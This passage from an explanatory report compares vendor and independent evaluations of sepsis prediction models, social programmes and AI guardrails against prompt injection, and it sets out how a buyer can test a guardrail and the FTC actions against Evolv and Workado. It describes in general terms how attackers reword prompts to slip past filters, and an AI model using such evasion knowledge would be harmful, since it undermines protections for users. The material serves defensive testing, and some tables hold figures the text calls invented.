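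Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran what they described as the first independent test. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The table also shows results for a second version, which Epic released in 2022. An area under the curve of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

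| | Epic's figures for area under the curve | Outside researchers' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan |
| Version 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems |

At the threshold Michigan was using, the first version of the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues found that in 660 of the 843 cases, the patient got antibiotics in good time. The model therefore identified 183 patients whose treatment was late, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

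Epic replied that the hospital should have tuned the model first and that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. Changing the threshold also can't improve the area under the curve.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Another hospital used diagnosis codes and got an area under the curve of 0.834, close to Epic's own figures. After that hospital turned the alerts on, deaths fell among some high-scoring patients, but a before-and-after comparison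 can't show that the alerts were responsible.

Later tests that used a clinical definition of sepsis were mostly discouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two county emergency departments, where the model's first version caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

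The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It performed better than the first version at every site and on every measure. Two of the researchers had also worked on the critical 2021 study, so leniency is unlikely to explain why their results agreed with Epic's figures.

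The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was ready, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, and hospitals that skip this step may get worse results.

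A model's measured accuracy can depend as much on the method of calculation as on the choice of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Doctors see the scores as they arrive and can't know which will be the highest, so the lower figure is closer to their experience of the alerts. The paper is a preprint from a single group, and Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in a similar comparison.

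### What the cases share

In all these cases, the benefit depended on what people would have got without the product. MST and nurse visits added less where ordinary services seem to have been good, and in most of the sepsis cases that Epic's first model caught at Michigan, the patient got antibiotics promptly anyway. Triple P's figures come mainly from comparisons with no help, so they show little about whether it works better than another parenting course.

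Epic's model was much easier to test than the social programmes. Michigan already had the scores and patients' records on its computers, so the researchers could test ten months of use without changing anyone's care. Researchers testing MST have to recruit families, assign them at random and follow them for years. But the slower trials measured whether people's lives improved, while neither study by Wong and his colleagues was designed to show whether the model saved lives. Even an accurate alert won't save lives if staff ignore it or already know the patient is ill.

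After outside testing, Epic and D.A.R.E. replaced their products, while the developers of MST and Triple P, who had more evidence to draw on, mainly defended theirs. Of the two replacements, only Epic's has since done well in a large outside test. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

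## Which of these lessons apply to AI safety tools, and what can a buyer do?

People who sell guardrails and people who sell school programmes face similar temptations when they test their products, most clearly in choosing what to measure. Pupils in a vocabulary programme do best on the words it taught, and a guardrail does best on attacks like those its developers had in mind. That may be why Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 did far better on Meta's private benchmark than on one of the public sets that Waibl and colleagues used.

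ShieldAgent, a model that judges whether an AI agent has behaved safely, is a similar case. Its developers claimed a score of 91.5%. In the tests for *AgentAuditor* (2025), it scored well below that on two benchmarks and below it on a third, though it still beat GPT-4o on several. The testers were presenting their own evaluator, so they had some reason to find fault.

Vendors probably leave failures unpublished too, but this is hard to prove because nobody can count tests they never mention. The nearest evidence concerns AI models rather than guardrails. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting was weak in areas where bad results could damage their reputation or attract regulators. Some interviewees blamed a lack of staff and of meaningful tests, so a company that reports little isn't always hiding something.

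Guardrails also perform worse at new sites because they receive unfamiliar messages, whereas school programmes weaken because they have to run with ordinary teachers and budgets. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a filter that searched for number patterns. The filter blocked a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as payment cards, and it missed real card numbers written with dots between the digits. Every company has its own formats for orders and invoices, so a mistake that never occurs in the vendor's test could happen daily at a customer's site.

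### Where the comparison breaks down

Teachers can carry out a programme half-heartedly, but a classifier runs the same way everywhere if the version and settings are the same. Fidelity is therefore largely a matter of configuration for these tools. A deployer can usually check in an afternoon which categories are on, where the threshold is set and whether the filter scans tool calls.

Guardrails also face opponents. A good trial of a phonics course stays informative for years because nobody is trying to defeat the course, but a guardrail can become less effective without changing as attackers learn what it misses. Computer security research addresses this problem more than school research does. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems began requiring in 2020 that testers adapt their attacks to the defence, and researchers are now starting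 to apply the same correction to language models.

The product can also change overnight, and so can the model it protects. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In nine of its attack tests, a probe that kept its old threshold after a model update had its detection rate for the targeted category fall by at least ten percentage points.

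A guardrail result may go out of date much faster than the result of a school trial, but buyers can replace it much sooner. A sound study of a school reform model takes years, whereas a buyer can rerun a guardrail test in hours once somebody has collected and labelled the messages.

### Suspected but not shown

A developer effect for guardrails is plausible, but nobody has shown one. The evidence is a few pairs of figures, such as Meta's and Check Point's claims and the lower results from Waibl and colleagues. The figures in each pair came from different test items and possibly different settings. People also notice large gaps more than small ones. Qwen3Guard is a counterexample because it ranked first at detecting harmful requests on the same independent benchmark.

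The largest relevant collection of results again concerns AI models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 scores for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Among 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 had differences above the paper's 5% threshold. This shows that scores often depend on who reports them or how they set up the test. It would show a developer effect only if developers' scores were consistently higher than those from other organisations.

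Developers also make such gaps hard to explain. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders supplied only 16.6% of them.

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect in education by comparing developers' and outsiders' studies of the same programmes. A guardrail study could go further, because researchers can rerun the software. They would list every guardrail with a published accuracy figure, from the vendor or from an independent tester, and register their plan. For each figure, they would write new test items to match the description of the original test, then run the tool at its default settings. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

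| Who published the score | Published detection rate | Rate on new items of the same kind | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 96% | 82% | 14 |
| Independent testers | 88% | 80% | 8 |

Independent scores would probably fall too, since vendors may have trained on public benchmarks. Only the extra six points would count as a developer effect. The study would need to make the same comparison for false-positive rates, because a vendor can improve either the detection rate or the false-positive rate by worsening the other.

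To find the cause, researchers could start with the vendor's test items and settings and change one thing at a time. If the score falls when they switch to default settings, the vendor had tuned the product for its test. If it falls only when they switch to new items, the original items were probably easier or too familiar. Vendors with private benchmarks would have to cooperate, and the researchers could publish a list of those that refused.

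The main obstacle is the small number of products. If the gap's standard deviation across tools were about 15 points, a study of 20 tools would have a margin of error of about seven points and could easily miss a six-point effect. Forty tools would reduce the margin to about five points, but even *BELLS-O* covered only 19 specialised guardrails. The study also couldn't count failed tests that vendors had never published, unless vendors registered tests before running them.

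### A buyer's own test

A buyer doesn't have to wait for that study. Suppose an online retailer has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and drafts replies, and that it handles 200,000 emails a month. (All the results in this example are invented.)

The retailer should first write down the harm it wants to reduce, specifically enough to count incidents, such as "The assistant reveals one customer's order or address to someone else." "Prompt injection" is too vague, because an injection that makes the assistant write a poem barely harms the retailer. It also helps to write down the effect of a false alarm, such as a customer waiting a day for a human reply.

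Next, the retailer draws a random sample of 4,000 real emails from the past few weeks. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, the sample will contain only about four, so staff have to supply more. They might adapt 250 published attacks to the retailer's system, all aimed at the harm they wrote down. One tester should also spend a day or two rewording attacks that the guardrail blocks, as a real attacker would. The results for these reworded attacks depend on the tester's skill, so the retailer should report them separately.

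Privacy rules may require the retailer to remove personal data from the emails first. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used Microsoft's Presidio tool to do this with its own data. However, deleting every number would also delete the order references that set off false alarms. It's better to replace each number with an invented one in the same format.

Two people then label the sampled emails as harmful or harmless without seeing any tool's results, because someone who knows that the guardrail flagged an email will look harder for something wrong with it. At ten seconds an email, the labelling takes each person about 11 hours.

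The retailer uses 1,000 of the emails and 50 of the attacks to choose a threshold, and keeps the rest for the test. Near-duplicates need to be in the same set, or the test will include texts much like those used to choose the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure* treats two texts as near-duplicates if at least half of the three-word sequences found in either text appear in both. The retailer also decides before the test what result would justify buying, such as preventing at least half of the leaks while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless emails.

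Teams sometimes depart from plans like this. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* discloses that its team saw some of the scores before the official run of a registered test, and afterwards based one count on eight cases instead of nine. It reports both counts, so readers can judge whether these departures mattered. A buyer's team can report its own departures in the same way.

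To find out what the guardrail adds, the retailer sends the 200 remaining attacks through the whole assistant with no guardrail, with the candidate guardrail, and with a general-purpose model prompted to do the guardrail's job.

| Set-up | Attacks that leak data, out of 200 | Harmless emails flagged, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 24 | 0 |
| Candidate guardrail | 9 | 12 |
| Prompted general model | 7 | 45 |

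The assistant resists 176 of the attacks without help, so the guardrail's benefit is the 15 leaks it prevented, however many attacks it flagged. The general model prevented two more, which could easily be chance, but it flagged almost four times as many harmless emails. Over a month, it would delay about 3,000 customers instead of 800. The retailer would probably choose the guardrail.

Only one thing should change between test runs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested a defence for models that handle images, using the same attack, prompts and judge throughout. The defence had a statistically significant benefit in either three of four cases or none, depending only on the text in one of its slots.

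The sample size limits what the retailer can conclude. Twelve false alarms in 3,000 emails mean a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.7%, or 400 to 1,400 emails a month, which is precise enough for this decision. With no false alarms at all, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.1%. The guardrail prevented 63% of the leaks, but the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 81%, because only 24 attacks succeeded against the unprotected assistant. To narrow that range, the retailer would need more attacks that succeed without the guardrail.

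A tool that passes can then run on live traffic for a few weeks in observe-only mode, recording what it would have blocked. Staff read the flagged emails and look for types of ordinary email that the sample missed, such as returns after Christmas. The tool does not protect the assistant during this period, so the retailer should leave any default filter on and keep the assistant's permissions narrow.

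The retailer should repeat the test after every update to the guardrail, the main model or the assistant's instructions, and perhaps monthly if the vendor doesn't announce its updates. A cloud vendor could keep the test items, so some items should be new each time. Young points to LiveBench, a public benchmark whose questions change every month for a similar reason.

Software may eventually help between tests. *CorrectGuard* trains a second model to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict on a message is right, so that nobody has to read the traffic. But training that model requires examples with known answers, and each guardrail needs its own because guardrails make different mistakes. The second model might warn the retailer that something has changed, but it can't replace the labelled sample.

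### What a small organisation can drop

The full test would take perhaps a week of staff time, which is too much for a charity with one technical employee and 2,000 messages a month. The charity can use the default threshold, have one person do the labelling, and skip the tests involving a general model and a persistent attacker. Published independent results can narrow the choice to one or two tools.

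The charity should still run about 300 of its own ordinary messages through the tool, and about 30 attacks both with the guardrail on and with it off. If the tool flags none of the 300, it will probably block no more than about 20 harmless messages a month. Thirty attacks are too few to tell a good guardrail from a slightly better one, but they can show that the filter isn't connected or adds nothing. The charity should repeat the test after updates. If its assistant doesn't need to send email, removing that permission takes only a few minutes and could protect people more than any filter.

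### Tiers, registers and contracts

Few buyers will test guardrails this carefully themselves, so large purchasers may have to give vendors a reason to publish better evidence. A health service could sort guardrails into evidence tiers, as US law does for school programmes. The top tier would be for tools that did well in an independent test on private items, and the bottom tier would be for tools with only a vendor's figure.

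The tiers should count every registered test of a guardrail's current version, not follow the school rule that one good study is enough, because a vendor could run dozens of tests in a week and publish the best. A rating should also expire when the product changes substantially. Even with these rules, vendors would tune their products to whatever test decided the top tier. Free classifiers might also stay at the bottom because nobody would pay to have them tested, although several of them did well in *BELLS-O*.

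Registration would address unpublished failures if it required results to be published. Under SecureIQLab's plan, the report lists products that vendors withdraw but omits their scores. Vendors can decline parts of the test if they say so beforehand, and the report discloses this. A stricter register would publish every completed result and let the vendor attach a reply. It would need an exception for genuine testing errors, since the dispute between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike showed that laboratories make them.

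Registration is far from normal practice in AI testing. Reuel and colleagues recorded 635 benchmarks, with a field for a link to a registered plan, and the field was empty for all of them, though their automated collection may have missed some plans. Vendors are unlikely to start registering tests voluntarily, but a cloud marketplace or government buyer could refuse to list products whose vendors don't register their tests.

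Buyers can also get some of this through their contracts, without waiting for anyone else. A buyer can ask for the right to test the product and publish the results, notice of updates, time on the old version while it retests, and the right to end the contract if error rates get much worse. A small customer may not get these terms, but a bank or a government department might, and the results it publishes would help other buyers. Some guardrail vendors have at least accepted the principle of independent testing. The buyer's guidance that NSS Labs developed with them lists "measurable, independent validation practices" among its priorities.

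Insurers could ask for evidence before covering losses caused by AI systems. They could also compare claims from clients that use different tools, which no single deployer can do. However, if insurers ask only whether a client has a guardrail, clients can comply without showing that it works. It would be more useful to ask for the measured false-positive rate and the number of attacks that succeed with the guardrail on and off. Insurers will probably ask for these figures only once claims are common enough for them to affect prices.

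### The Evolv and Workado cases

Regulators can also act against vendors whose claims lack evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done so in two cases involving detection products, though neither product was a guardrail.

Evolv sells AI-powered walk-through weapons scanners and had them in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that the company falsely advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons and ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. As with a guardrail, changing the threshold reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

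The case also involved Evolv's advertised claim that a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, had tested its scanner. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv had released a 25-page report but withheld a 52-page one, which showed that the scanner detected only 58% of knives. Somebody later released the longer report by mistake in response to a records request.

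Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It said the inquiry was about past marketing and that it had always encouraged customers to run independent tests, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The December 2024 court order bars Evolv from making performance claims without "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

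Some schools also got the right to cancel their contracts, but not a refund of what they had already paid. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), excludes schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because those schools had seen how well the scanners worked. A buyer that tries a tool first therefore can't count on a regulator to release it from a bad contract, which is another reason to negotiate an exit clause.

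Workado's product, a classifier that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, is closer to a guardrail. Workado advertised it as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, the developers had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, while customers mostly used it for marketing text. The 98% figure might have been reasonable for academic writing, much as a guardrail's score might be reasonable for the attacks its vendor tested.

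The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). A similar rule for guardrail vendors would save buyers a lot of trouble.

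The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products themselves. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that users could have misused to produce fake reviews. But *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the agency still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. DLA Piper (2026) concludes from a recent advertising case that the agency will also act when the customers are businesses, as most guardrail buyers are.

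Enforcement is still a weak substitute for testing. The Evolv order covered contracts from as early as April 2022, so some schools had used the scanners for more than two years before they could leave their contracts. It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. A vendor can also avoid the question by advertising "advanced protection" with no figures, which would leave buyers with even less to check. Enforcement would probably work best if buyers also insisted on performance figures.

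### Cost, secrecy and delay

The cost of testing falls hardest on small vendors and small buyers, but most of it is labour, and organisations can share much of that. Twenty hospitals, for example, could pay one team to write attacks and test five products. Each hospital could then check for false alarms on a few hundred of its own messages. Rerunning the test later would cost each hospital little. Tests of free classifiers need a public funder, because no vendor has much reason to pay for them.

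Publishing results can also help attackers, who might learn from a report that a named product misses text drawn in symbols. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing error rates for broad categories, keeping the working prompts private and giving the vendor time to fix serious flaws. SecureIQLab plans to disclose new vulnerabilities privately first. Attackers can already probe free classifiers on their own computers, so keeping those results secret mostly keeps buyers uninformed. For a closed commercial product, it seems reasonable to delay publication briefly but not to let the vendor block it permanently.

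Demanding evidence could leave systems unprotected for longer. That matters for an assistant that is already answering the public, so its deployer should usually switch on a cheap or default filter first and test it during the first month. Waiting for evidence makes more sense before a deployer signs a multi-year contract or gives an agent new powers because a guardrail is in place. The deployer can then keep its current restrictions while it tests, so the delay is inconvenient but doesn't reduce safety.
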